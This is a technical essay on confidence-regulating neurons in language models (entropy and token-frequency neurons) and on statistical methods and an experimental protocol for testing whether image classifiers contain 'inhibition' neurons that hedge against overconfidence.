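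The large weights suggested that the neurons were useful, because weight decay tends to shrink weights that don't reduce the loss. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for how such a neuron could affect the output without directly changing the logits.

### Changing what the logits are divided by

Each layer of GPT-2 adds its output to a running list of numbers, which has 768 entries in the smallest version. Layer normalisation then divides this list by its standard deviation, so a neuron in the final layer can affect the logits both directly and by changing the divisor.

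In the earlier example, the scores for cat, dog and fox are 8, 2 and 0 before division by a standard deviation of 2, so "cat" gets 93.6%. If a neuron adds numbers to the list in a pattern that the last linear layer ignores, the scores stay the same. But if those numbers raise the standard deviation to 4, the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and "cat" falls to 73.6%, while the order of the classes doesn't change.

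This example also shows why the output weights have to be large. If the neuron's contribution is uncorrelated with the rest of the list, their variances add, so raising the standard deviation from 2 to 4 requires a contribution with a standard deviation of √(16 − 4), or about 3.5. Even shrinking the logits by 10%, which lowers "cat" only to 91.4%, requires a contribution with a standard deviation of about 0.97, nearly half that of the rest of the list.

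The mechanism depends on patterns that have almost no effect on the last linear layer's output. Stolfo and colleagues looked for them with a singular value decomposition, which splits the layer's weight matrix into separate directions and measures how strongly the matrix passes on each one. In GPT-2 Small, the strength drops to almost zero at around the 755th of the 768 directions. The output weights of the entropy neurons lie almost entirely within the last few directions. It is surprising that training leaves a few directions nearly unused, because the matrix turns 768 inputs into more than 50,000 logits and there is no obvious reason to discard any of the inputs.

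Dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, may encourage this. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of the language model Pythia 160M that differed only in the use of dropout. The version with dropout had smaller singular values, especially among the last ten or so. They suggest that entropy neurons are more common in models trained with dropout, but they compared only the weight matrices, not the number of these neurons.

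### Separating the two routes

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its mean and measured the change in the loss twice. They recomputed the divisor to get the neuron's total effect, then kept the divisor at its original value to get only the direct effect. They did this for six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, using 25,600 tokens of ordinary web text.

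The two measurements differed substantially for the entropy neurons but not significantly for the random neurons. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Since the measurements differ only in whether the divisor is allowed to change, this is strong evidence for the indirect route.

The route accounts for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that architecture and training explain the difference between models, but they did not test either explanation.

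The experiment shows how these neurons act. Because it averages the absolute change in the loss, it doesn't show whether they make the model more or less confident, or whether the change is an improvement. A neuron could also raise confidence through the same mechanism, by cancelling part of what is already in the ignored directions and so reducing the divisor.

### A neuron that hedges

Stolfo and colleagues examined the direction of the effect in one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, neuron 11.2378, which is in the last layer. They reset its activation to its mean whenever it exceeded that mean, and compared the loss on each token with and without this change.

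With the neuron working normally, the loss was slightly higher on tokens the model predicted correctly and much lower on some tokens where it was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model was almost sure that "Mes" would continue with "otherapy", but the text continued differently, and the neuron reduced the resulting spike in the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B gave a similar result. Limiting its activation lowered the entropy, which raised the loss on wrong predictions and lowered it on correct ones.

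This is the pattern of hedging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Spreading out the probabilities, even at random, raises the loss on correct predictions and lowers it on confident errors. To show that a neuron improves calibration, one must show that it is most active when the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy, or at least that it lowers the average loss. Baroni and colleagues give some evidence of a lower average loss, reporting that ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium raised the loss. Ablating all three reduced the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%, so the benefit is small.

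Repeated text shows more clearly when neuron 11.2378 becomes active. If a passage occurs twice, a language model can predict the second copy very confidently by using induction heads, which are attention heads that find the previous occurrence of the current token and raise the score of whatever followed it. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and, during the second copy, capped the neuron's activation at its mean on the first. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been substantially reducing the model's confidence. Capping two of the other entropy neurons in the same way slightly raised the entropy.

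They then disabled three induction heads by making them attend only to the first token of the text. Disabling the most influential head substantially lowered the neuron's activation, and disabling all three brought the activation close to its level on the first copy. The induction heads therefore cause at least part of the neuron's activity.

This bears on the calibration argument's premise that a hidden unit can detect when the network is likely to be wrong. Neuron 11.2378 responds to a sign that the model is relying on repetition, and that reliance often makes the model very confident. In these artificial passages the confidence was justified because the second copy was always exact, so the neuron probably made the predictions worse. In ordinary text, a phrase can begin like an earlier one and end differently, so the same confidence can be misplaced. Stolfo and colleagues also found consistent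 changes in activation and entropy on 1,000 natural passages that contained a repeated run of six tokens.

An entropy neuron is closest to leading-class inhibition, because it lowers whichever answer is ahead and does not count evidence against any particular token.

### Token frequency neurons

With no information about the context, a language model does best by giving each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training text. Stolfo and colleagues found that when Pythia 410M is less confident, its predictions tend to be closer to these frequencies. They also found neurons that change how close the predictions are to the frequencies, and they call these token frequency neurons.

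Such a neuron adds to each token's logit an amount proportional to

v_t = log f_t − m

where f_t is the frequency of token t and m is the average of log f over the vocabulary. If all the logits were equal, adding v_t to each would give exactly the token frequencies. To identify the neurons, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron in the final layer with and without letting the logits change in the direction of v. The effect of a token frequency neuron shrank considerably when they held this direction fixed. They found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B as well.

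One of them, neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M, lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This moves the predictions closer to the token frequencies, because on average the model predicts common tokens more often than they occur. The neuron also makes the model less confident and raises the loss on correct predictions.

Token frequency neurons don't depend on the normalisation step. They add to the logits in fixed proportions, like the final features of an image classifier. They can also meet the definition of an inhibition neuron more literally than entropy neurons do, since a neuron that lowers the logits of common tokens lowers the correct token's logit whenever that token is common.

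### Removing the normalisation

If entropy neurons act through the divisor, they should stop working when the divisor is constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 models they had retrained to work without layer normalisation. The same neurons still stood out, with large output weights that hardly affect the logits, but ablating the top three in GPT-2 Medium no longer changed the loss or the entropy. In a control model retrained for the same length of time with normalisation, ablation still had an effect, though a smaller one than in the original.

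The models without normalisation were also more overconfident:

| Model | Entropy, original | Entropy, no normalisation | ECE, original | ECE, no normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.86 | 2.53 | 1.9% (corrected) | 3.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.40 | 2.38 | 2.2% | 2.5% |

Baroni and colleagues report the original ECE of GPT-2 Medium as 0.0019, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. The value lies outside this interval and is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019. Removing normalisation therefore nearly doubled the calibration error, rather than increasing it eighteenfold as the printed figure implies.

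The disabled neurons explain only part of the overconfidence. In GPT-2 Medium, removing normalisation reduced the entropy by 12%, about four times as much as ablating the top three entropy neurons in the original model. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three neurons in the retrained control model gave the same entropy as removing normalisation, but the losses differed by 2%. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence also has other causes, such as attention and feed-forward layers having to process more variable inputs.

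GPT-2 XL fits the account less well. Removing normalisation hardly worsened its calibration and left it slightly less confident than the retrained control, which had an entropy of 2.36. Baroni and colleagues also report that ablating its top three entropy neurons changed confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models, but their description of that direction does not match their result for GPT-2 Medium.

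### Do these neurons explain changes in confidence?

Developers usually tune a language model to follow instructions after its initial training, and the tuned model is often more overconfident than the original. If entropy neurons controlled confidence, one might expect tuning to alter them. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared five pairs of original and tuned models from the Llama and Mistral families. In each model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and selected the ten whose effect on the logits was most uniform. The two models in each pair shared eight to ten of these neurons, with very similar weights.

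Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence, but their evidence only supports the narrower claim that changes in these neurons' output weights don't explain it. A neuron's effect also depends on its activation, and tuning could make the earlier layers activate the same neuron less often. Ruling that out would require comparing the neurons' activations in both models on the same text and ablating the neurons in each.

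In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) ablated entropy neurons to test whether these neurons restrain copying from the prompt. They gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer came from the prompt (Italy), from what the model had learned (France) or from neither. They then replaced the entropy neurons' activations with their averages and compared the results with those from ablating 100 random sets of neurons.

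In Phi-1.5, ablating the neurons switched 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither source to the one in the prompt, compared with 0.3% for the random sets. Of the answers that came from the model's own knowledge, only 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2%. The neurons therefore seem to suppress copying, but they rarely determine the answer. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, ablating them changed more answers than 91% and 92.5% of the random sets did, respectively, so the effect is harder to distinguish from chance.

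Changing the divisor can't explain most of these switches. Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's most probable token, and dividing all the logits by a larger number leaves the highest one highest. A switch happens only if the neurons' small direct effects, or constants that some models add after the division, change which token ranks highest. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the main mechanism, which changes how confident the model is in its answer.

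### Correction in the last few layers

Other parts of a model may regulate confidence too. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) studied where this happens. They applied the final normalisation and the last linear layer to the running list after every layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Their main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

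In Phi-2, which has 32 layers, accuracy rose from about layer 22 and levelled off by layer 26. The ECE kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell over the last few layers, while accuracy hardly changed. The model thus seems to reach an answer, become overconfident and then correct its confidence. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B showed similar trends. However, training adapts the last linear layer only to the final layer's output, so applying it to earlier layers could cause some of their apparent overconfidence.

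Joshi and colleagues also removed the weakest 5%, 10% or 15% of directions from the last linear layer. The ECE changed little, which they take to mean that these directions contribute only slightly to calibration. But this does not test entropy neurons properly. The model computes the divisor before the last linear layer, when the neurons' contributions are still in the running list, so the neurons can still affect the output indirectly through the divisor.

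A direction calculated from the changes the last three layers make to the running list worked better. Adding a small amount of it reduced the ECE without reducing accuracy, and a direction calculated from humanities questions also worked on other subjects. The calculated direction did not lie mainly within the weakest directions, so it probably works differently from entropy neurons. Directions obtained in this way did not generalise to Mistral and LLaMA-2, which suggests that the correction is at least partly specific to each model.

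### Components that lower the leading answer directly

An inhibition neuron in an image classifier would more closely resemble a component that lowers the score of one particular answer. One example is the attention head in GPT-2 Small described earlier, which lowers the score of a predicted token if it has already appeared in the text. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression and argue that it improves the model's calibration by preventing naive copying. Unlike an entropy neuron, the head can change which token scores highest.

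The head is also one of the two that lower the correct name's score in the task that Zhang and Nanda used. The correct answer in that task is a name that has already appeared, so a head that discourages copying hurts performance. Someone who studied only that task would conclude that the head makes the model worse. Similarly, a unit in an image classifier that lowers the correct class's score on one set of photographs could be useful on the whole dataset.

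McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, report a more general form of this behaviour, in which late feed-forward layers in a language model lower the score of whichever token is currently most likely. They also found that later layers partly compensated when one attention layer was removed. Suppression alone can produce such compensation. Suppose a late layer removes 30% of the leading answer's lead. If the lead is 6, the layer removes 1.8 and leaves 4.2. Ablating an earlier neuron that supplied 2 of the 6 reduces the lead to 4, so the layer removes only 1.2 and leaves 2.8. The final lead falls by 1.4 rather than 2, although no backup component has taken over.

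Lowering the leading answer doesn't necessarily improve calibration either. If the late layer always removed 30% of the lead, the earlier layers could do the same with smaller weights. Suppression helps calibration only if it depends on some other sign of a likely error. For the copy suppression head, that sign is the token's earlier appearance in the text.

### What could carry over to image classifiers

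Entropy neurons work only if the network divides its activations by a number that varies with the input. A ResNet has no such step between its final features and its logits, and its batch normalisation uses fixed values after training, so it can't have neurons that work this way. An earlier neuron could still make the network less confident by suppressing many final features at once, but this would subtract from the features rather than divide them all by the same number.

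Vision Transformers and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, both apply layer normalisation just before their last linear layer, so they could have entropy neurons. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

A Vision Transformer may have more room for this mechanism than GPT-2 does. ViT-B/16 has 768 final features. If it classifies images into 10 classes, the probabilities depend on only nine differences between logits, so at least 759 of the 768 directions can affect the probabilities only through LayerNorm's divisor. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, there need not be any such directions, and training would have to produce them, as it produced the few in GPT-2.

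Token frequency neurons would not need layer normalisation, so a ResNet could have an equivalent that raises or lowers each class according to how common it is. In a dataset with the same number of images in each class, such as CIFAR-10, every v_t would be zero and the neuron would have no effect. In a set of skin photographs where most lesions are benign, a neuron that lowered "benign" whenever the network relied too heavily on that class would lower the correct class on most of the images that activated it.

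The incentive to hedge is probably weaker for image classifiers, which may memorise nearly all of their training labels. By contrast, the next token of a text is often uncertain, and developers typically train language models on too much text for them to memorise most of it.

Some evidence also suggests that image classifiers don't correct their confidence in the last layers, unlike language models, which seem to. Joshi and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wang and Zhang in which the middle layers of networks such as ResNet and VGG gave better-calibrated predictions than the last layers. However, Wang and Zhang trained a separate classifier on each layer, so part of the difference could come from that training.

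The experiment on GPT-2 Small could be run on a Vision Transformer with almost no changes. One would ablate each neuron in the last block twice, once with the divisor free to change and once with it fixed, and look for neurons whose effect mostly disappears when the divisor is fixed. This comparison ignores the direction of the effect, so one would also have to check whether these neurons reduce confidence mainly on images where confidence exceeds accuracy.

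## Telling inhibition apart from noise and redundancy

Anyone who ablates every neuron in a layer will find some that seem to lower the correct class, even if the network has no inhibition neurons. Five other kinds of neuron can look like one:

- A noisy neuron raises the correct class's log-odds on some images and lowers them on others, with an average effect of about zero over the class. On a small sample of images, the average can be negative by chance.
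- A dead neuron has the same activation, usually zero, on every image. Its output weights can be strongly negative, but it never responds to anything.
- A redundant neuron has an activation that one can compute, at least approximately, from those of other neurons in its layer.
- A cancelling pair consists of two neurons that fire together but have output weights of opposite sign, so most of their effects cancel.
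- A rival-class detector responds to features of another class, and lowers the correct class when it fires on the wrong picture.

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes redundant neurons from prunable ones, which can be removed with hardly any change to the output. A dead neuron, which has zero activation, is prunable. Because a redundant neuron may not be prunable, ablating a neuron on its own can't show whether it is redundant.

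### Chance findings among 2,048 neurons

ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features. If none of them affected the log-odds of "cat" on average, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 102 false positives. Testing each one against all 1,000 ImageNet classes would produce about 102,000.

False positives can also appear to have large effects. Suppose every neuron's effect on the log-odds averages zero but has a standard deviation of 0.3 from image to image. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so each neuron's average over a class has a standard error of 0.3/√50, or about 0.042. If the neurons vary independently, the lowest of the 2,048 averages will be around −0.15, yet that neuron's expected effect on 50 new images is zero. Selecting neurons on one set of images and measuring their effects on another avoids this bias.

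In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ablated neurons one at a time in AlexNets, including one trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, and found that a few classes became slightly more accurate. These classes had no meaningful connection to what the ablated neuron responded to. With 365 classes and 200 validation images per class, chance can easily produce a small gain in the class that improves most, so these gains are not evidence of inhibition.

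The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for multiple tests, divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so with 2,048 neurons each would need a p-value below 0.000024. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on groups of neurons. This procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most k · 0.05/m, and treats the first k as significant. If 100 of the 2,048 neurons had p-values below 0.0024, one could treat all 100 as significant and expect about five to be false positives. The procedure assumes that the tests are independent, but neurons in one layer often respond to the same things.

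### Controls that a real effect should beat

A small p-value shows only that an effect is probably not zero. With enough images, nearly any neuron with unequal output weights will pass a significance test, so we also need to know how large an effect would arise without inhibition.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why trained networks should be compared with networks that have random weights. In one experiment, simple classifiers read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, a language model. Every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of the model with random weights. In an untrained image classifier, about half of the final features have a negative weight to "cat", so finding 1,000 such features in a trained classifier would not by itself show that it had learned to inhibit that class.

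Shuffling the labels of the test images is another control. One assigns the label "cat" to random pictures, measures each neuron's effect on the log-odds of "cat" over those pictures, and repeats this B times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with an effect at least as strong) / (B + 1)

With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 2,048 neurons would take at least 40,959 shuffles. Recording the strongest effect of any neuron in each shuffle, and comparing each neuron's real effect with these maximums, takes less computation. This corrects for all the neurons at once, even if they are correlated, and 99 shuffles are enough to reach a p-value of 0.01.

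This control excludes neurons that lower "cat" equally on every picture, such as the channel that set a threshold in the green-pixel network. It doesn't exclude a neuron from a cancelling pair, because that neuron may fire much more on cats than on anything else.

As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions instead of single neurons. They rotated a layer's activations at random, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero and rotated back, which removes a random mixture of neurons. Removing single neurons did more damage to particular classes than removing random directions, though the difference in overall accuracy was small. To test a suspected inhibition neuron, one would subtract random vectors of the same length as the change that ablation makes, and count how often they raise the correct class's log-odds at least as much as ablation does. If they rarely do, the neuron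 has an unusually strong effect for the size of the change, but it could still be a rival-class detector.

The finding should also recur after retraining the network from different random initial weights. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, averaged their ablation results over 35 to 50 such networks per dataset. But a neuron in one network may have no exact counterpart in another. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, cite evidence that separately trained networks represent overlapping sets of patterns even when their individual neurons differ. Comparing the number of inhibition neurons and their total effect across networks therefore makes more sense than looking for the same neuron in each.

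### A weight of −2 that is part of a +1

Suppose neurons A and B have identical activations on every image, and their weights to "cat" are +3 and −2, with no weight to other classes. Together they act like a single neuron with a weight of +1. But if their activation on cat images is 1, ablating B alone raises the cat logit by 2. B therefore meets the working definition of an inhibition neuron, and will do so on new images and whenever the measurement is repeated.

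Casper and colleagues give the general construction, which replaces a neuron of weight θ with two copies of weight ½(θ + b) and ½(θ − b). The output is the same for any b. Here θ is 1 and b is 5. A larger b would make B look like an even stronger inhibitor.

Weight decay discourages such pairs because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 13 for weights of +3 and −2 but only 0.5 if each neuron has a weight of 0.5. Since A and B have the same activation, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is the same for both weights, so plain gradient descent on that loss never changes the difference between them. Weight decay shrinks the difference at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times λ. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, a difference of 5 falls to about 0.4 after 50,000 steps. If the sum of the weights is still 1, they are then about 0.7 and 0.3, and neither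 is negative. The equation for the output weights given earlier also gives identical weights to two neurons with identical activations.

A large negative weight that survives long training with weight decay therefore suggests that the neuron does something its partner does not. But the learning rate usually falls during training, so the difference may stop shrinking before it has disappeared. The two neurons may also differ slightly, in a way that the network uses. One can rewrite their joint contribution as

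3a − 2b = 0.5 · (a + b) + 2.5 · (a − b)

where a and b now stand for the two activations. If B also fires on foxes and A does not, the second term separates cats from foxes. B's negative weight is then useful, but as evidence against "cat" rather than as a limit on confidence.

### Finding a neuron's partners

To find out whether a neuron has partners, one can predict its activation from the other neurons in the layer by linear regression:

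a_j = c_0 + Σ_i c_i · a_i + r_j

The remainder r_j is the part of neuron j's activation that a weighted sum of the other neurons' activations doesn't account for. Substituting this decomposition into the logit for class k adds w_kj · c_i to the weight of each other neuron i and leaves w_kj · r_j as neuron j's own contribution. For the cancelling pair, A's weight becomes 3 + (−2) · 1 = +1 and B contributes nothing.

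An ablation can test the same thing by replacing the neuron's activation with the value predicted from the layer's other neurons, rather than with zero or its mean. If the correct class's log-odds hardly change, everything the neuron does is available elsewhere in the layer.

The regression needs more images than neurons. ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class, and ResNet-50 has 2,047 other final features, so a regression on images of one class can fit almost perfectly even if the neurons are unrelated. It is better to use images of many classes and measure the fit on held-out images.

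An inhibition neuron can be redundant. If ten copies of a neuron each have an activation of 1 and a weight of −0.2 to the cat logit, ablating one raises the logit by only 0.2, while ablating all ten raises it by 2. The group lowers the cat logit even though each copy looks unimportant. Ablating A and B together, by contrast, lowers the cat logit by 1, so that pair supports "cat". Joint ablation tests whether a group lowers the correct class's logit.

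Researchers can add up the separate effects of final features on a logit, but they have to ablate neurons in earlier layers together to measure their combined effect. Amjad and colleagues cite work in which removing two neurons together often did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. If two neurons can each suppress the correct class without the other, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* implies that researchers should report both possibilities. Its example is a network whose output is on if either of two identical neurons is on, where preferring simpler explanations can't determine which one is responsible.

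Searching for a group of neurons can produce false positives. Zhou and colleagues built groups greedily, at each step removing the neuron that most reduced the accuracy of one class. Removing five neurons lowered that accuracy by about 28 percentage points on average and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. A similar search could look for neurons whose removal most raises the correct class's log-odds. Its result would need to be confirmed on images not used in the search, because each step picks the most extreme of many measurements.

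### How many neurons can a network lose?

How often a neuron has partners depends on the network. Much of the work on this question followed a 2018 paper in which Morcos and colleagues removed more and more neurons from image classifiers and measured their accuracy. Networks that had to memorise randomly assigned labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the five that did worst on new images also lost accuracy faster than the five that did best. Dropout protected networks with memorised labels only until the fraction of neurons removed reached about the fraction that dropout had switched off during training.

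Morcos and colleagues also found that a neuron's class selectivity (how much more it fires on one class than on the rest) hardly predicted how much its removal hurt the network. Zhou and colleagues replied that the damage is hard to see in overall accuracy. In their AlexNet for places, removing any one neuron lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, but could lower accuracy on a single class by up to 50 points. Removing a neuron that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2018 Morcos paper, accept this but note that selectivity was only weakly correlated with the largest loss for any class (about 0.22 in absolute value), and that many selective neurons were unimportant even for their own class.

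Amjad and colleagues suggest that part of the disagreement comes from mixing layers. In their small networks, more selective neurons were more important when they compared neurons within one layer, but not when they ranked neurons from all layers together. A search for inhibition neurons should therefore compare each neuron with controls from its own layer.

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues measured redundancy by keeping a random subset of a network's final features and setting the rest to zero, without retraining. In a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, about 100 of the 512 final features were enough to classify nearly all the training images correctly. For CIFAR-100, about 200 of 1,024 were enough. A linear regression on such a subset reproduced the whole layer almost perfectly, and the remaining error looked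 like independent noise. The layer therefore contained several near-copies of the same information.

These copies appeared only when the network was wide enough, was trained with weight decay and made no training errors. They did not appear in ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, even when the researchers widened the last layer to 8,192 neurons. That network still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and half of its final features could not reproduce the rest. ImageNet networks are therefore better for finding hedging neurons, because they still make training errors to hedge against and their neurons are less likely to have exact copies.

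It may still have partial ones. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) reports that many random subsets of an ImageNet ResNet-50's final features did about as well as the whole layer on other datasets, when each was given a newly trained last layer. The size of the subset needed depended on the dataset and the original training. In a version trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool the network, 10% of the neurons were enough to reach 90% on a standard measure of similarity to the full layer. This is compatible with the result of Doimo and colleagues, because doing well on an easier task is less demanding than reproducing every neuron.

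The effect of ablation also depends on training details. Casper and colleagues compared AlexNets that differed only in how their initial weights were set. With one method, wider networks were much more robust to random ablation. With the other, ablation remained damaging even as the neurons in wider networks became more correlated. A network can therefore have many redundant neurons and still be damaged by removing some of them, as in a cancelling pair.

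Redundancy also has limits. When Pochinkov and colleagues removed 90% rather than half of the attention neurons from their Vision Transformer, its ImageNet accuracy fell to 0.5% or less.

### What removal should do to calibration

If a neuron or group lowers the correct class to avoid overconfidence, removing it should slightly reduce the loss on right answers in held-out images, sharply increase the loss on confident errors, worsen calibration, and hardly change accuracy. Removing anything that spreads out the probabilities, such as the entropy neuron in GPT-2, causes the same two changes in loss, so the test depends on calibration and the average loss. The test also requires a network that is not already underconfident.

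Refitting a single temperature after removing the neuron tests whether it only reduced confidence overall. If the new temperature reverses the harm from removing it, the neuron was setting the overall scale of the logits. Otherwise, it was responding to particular images.

The damage to repair should be measured by the loss, because the ECE can be misleading here. Suppose 90% of the images a two-class network sees are clear and 10% are ambiguous, and the network is right on 99% of the clear images and 70% of the ambiguous ones. A hedging neuron lowers the network's confidence from 99% to 70% on the ambiguous images and has no effect on the clear ones.

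| | Intact | Neuron removed | Removed, temperature refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on clear images | 99% | 99% | 96.1% |
| Confidence on ambiguous images | 70% | 99% | 96.1% |
| Accuracy | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| ECE | 0% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Average loss | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.165 |

Refitting the temperature to 1.43 reverses less than a third of the increase in loss and leaves the network overconfident by 26 percentage points on ambiguous images, even though it brings the ECE back to zero. The ECE alone would suggest that the neuron had only set the overall scale, so one should also compare the losses, and the calibration on clear and ambiguous images separately. For a fair comparison, one should refit the intact network's temperature too, and fit both temperatures on images not used in the comparison.

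A neuron that lowers the score for "benign" by the same amount on every skin photograph doesn't respond to particular images, but adjusting a single temperature can't make up for removing it. Refitting one constant for each class along with the temperature would identify this case.

B, the negative unit in a cancelling pair, can pass the whole calibration test. Removing it leaves nothing to offset A's weight of +3, so the network becomes overconfident in "cat" on the images where A fires. The loss falls on cats and rises on animals the network mistakes for cats, as the overconfidence hypothesis predicts. The test therefore has to remove all the correlated units together. Removing both A and B takes away evidence for "cat" and raises the loss on cats.

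Removing a single neuron may change the loss very little, as it did for the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium. Comparing the loss on each image before and after removal helps because it cancels out the large differences between easy and difficult images. Resampling the images many times then shows how much the average change depends on a few confident errors.

### Each type against each test

The table lists the expected results for each type. "Group" means the neuron and any others whose activations correlate strongly with its own.

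| Type of neuron | Effect on correct class, new images | Effect of the group | Accuracy after removing the neuron | Loss after removal and refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | about zero on average | about zero | little change | little change |
| Dead | none | none | no change | no change |
| One of several inhibiting copies | lowers it slightly | lowers it more | little change | slightly higher |
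| Negative half of a cancelling pair | lowers it | raises it | may fall | higher |
| Rival-class detector | lowers it on some images, mostly misclassified ones | similar | falls | higher |
| Neuron that sets the overall scale | lowers it where it leads | lowers it | no change | repaired |
| Hedging neuron | lowers it mostly on ambiguous images | lowers it | little change | higher |

A weak detector of a rival class is the hardest alternative to rule out. If a neuron that detects fox features lowers "cat" from 99% to 70% on some pictures, "cat" is still the top class, so accuracy doesn't change and the results are identical to those of a hedging neuron. Adding features of particular rivals to the images can show what the neuron responds to. If it responds to blur or poor lighting as well as to foxes, hedging becomes more plausible. If it responds only to fox features, there may be no difference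 between hedging and counting evidence against "cat", because those features make "cat" less likely to be right.

### A protocol

No published study seems to have applied all of these tests to neurons in an image classifier. A full experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Train at least five networks from different random weights, with ordinary labels and without label smoothing or mixup. Choose a dataset on which they still make some training errors.
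2. Before looking at any neuron, fix the classes, the comparison value for the activations and the smallest effect that would count. Divide the held-out images into three sets, for selecting neurons, fitting temperatures and measuring effects.
3. On the first set, discard dead neurons and list those that meet the working definition. Regress each one on the rest of its layer and put strongly correlated neurons into groups.
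4. On the third set, ablate each neuron alone and with its group. Keep the groups that lower the correct class by more than shuffled labels and random directions would suggest, after correcting for the number of groups tested. This removes chance findings and cancelling pairs, but not rival-class detectors.
5. Remove each remaining group and compare accuracy, calibration and loss, before and after refitting the temperature and the class constants. This removes strong rival-class detectors and groups that only set the overall scale or a threshold.
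6. Check which images activate the group, and whether it acts mostly where confidence would otherwise exceed accuracy. Add features of rival classes, and separately add blur, to see which of them raises its activation.
7. Train another five networks with label smoothing and repeat the measurements.

The last step separates hedging from the effect of label smoothing, which also rewards lowering the correct class. If the neurons appear only with label smoothing, they probably help the network fit the smoothed targets. If they also appear without it, and act mainly on ambiguous images, hedging is the better explanation. Five networks trained with label smoothing and five trained without it are enough to detect a consistent difference. If label smoothing had no effect, the chance that all five smoothed networks would contain more of these neurons than any of the others is 1 in 252. With three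 networks in each group, it would be 1 in 20.

Even a neuron that passes every step may be unnecessary. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation shows what a neuron does in a trained network, but not whether the network needed to learn it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos addressed this limitation for class selectivity by penalizing it in the training loss. Their networks did not need selective neurons, and sometimes performed better without them.

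The equivalent experiment here would penalise neurons during training for lowering the correct class. If the resulting networks were more overconfident than ordinary ones with the same accuracy, this would be good evidence that inhibition neurons help to prevent overconfidence. If they were equally well calibrated, inhibition neurons would be dispensable, but ordinary networks might still use them to prevent overconfidence, because a penalised network could compensate with smaller weights. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that class selectivity is important mainly in the first epochs. Inhibition neurons might likewise matter most before the network has fitted its training labels, so the penalty should be applied at different stages of training in different runs.

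## What studies of image classifiers have found

Several research groups have removed neurons from image classifiers and found that the networks then recognised certain classes better. The removed neurons must have lowered the correct class's score relative to other classes on at least some images, so these results come closest to direct evidence for inhibition neurons. However, none of the groups set out to test the overconfidence hypothesis, and most measured only accuracy.

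### What a gain after removal can mean

Hedging usually leaves the top class unchanged, so it has little effect on accuracy. If removing a neuron raises accuracy on a class, the neuron was affecting which class ranked first, not only how confident the network was.

Such a neuron may still be useful. Suppose it fires on 100 ambiguous pictures, 40 of cats and 60 of dogs, and the network labels them all "dog" with the neuron and "cat" without it. Removing the neuron corrects the 40 cat pictures but makes the network misclassify the 60 dog pictures, so accuracy on cats rises while overall accuracy falls.

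The average loss on held-out images of every class is a better guide than the loss on cats alone, because removing the neuron would lower the loss on cats even if the neuron is hedging. If removing it lowers the average loss, the harm it did on those images outweighed any improvement in calibration.

### Ablations that help one class

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, switched off single units in a small network that classifies MNIST handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 units, and classified 94.6% of the 10,000 test digits correctly. Removing unit 3 from the first hidden layer reduced overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points but raised accuracy on fives by 5.7 points, the largest gain from removing any single unit in that layer.

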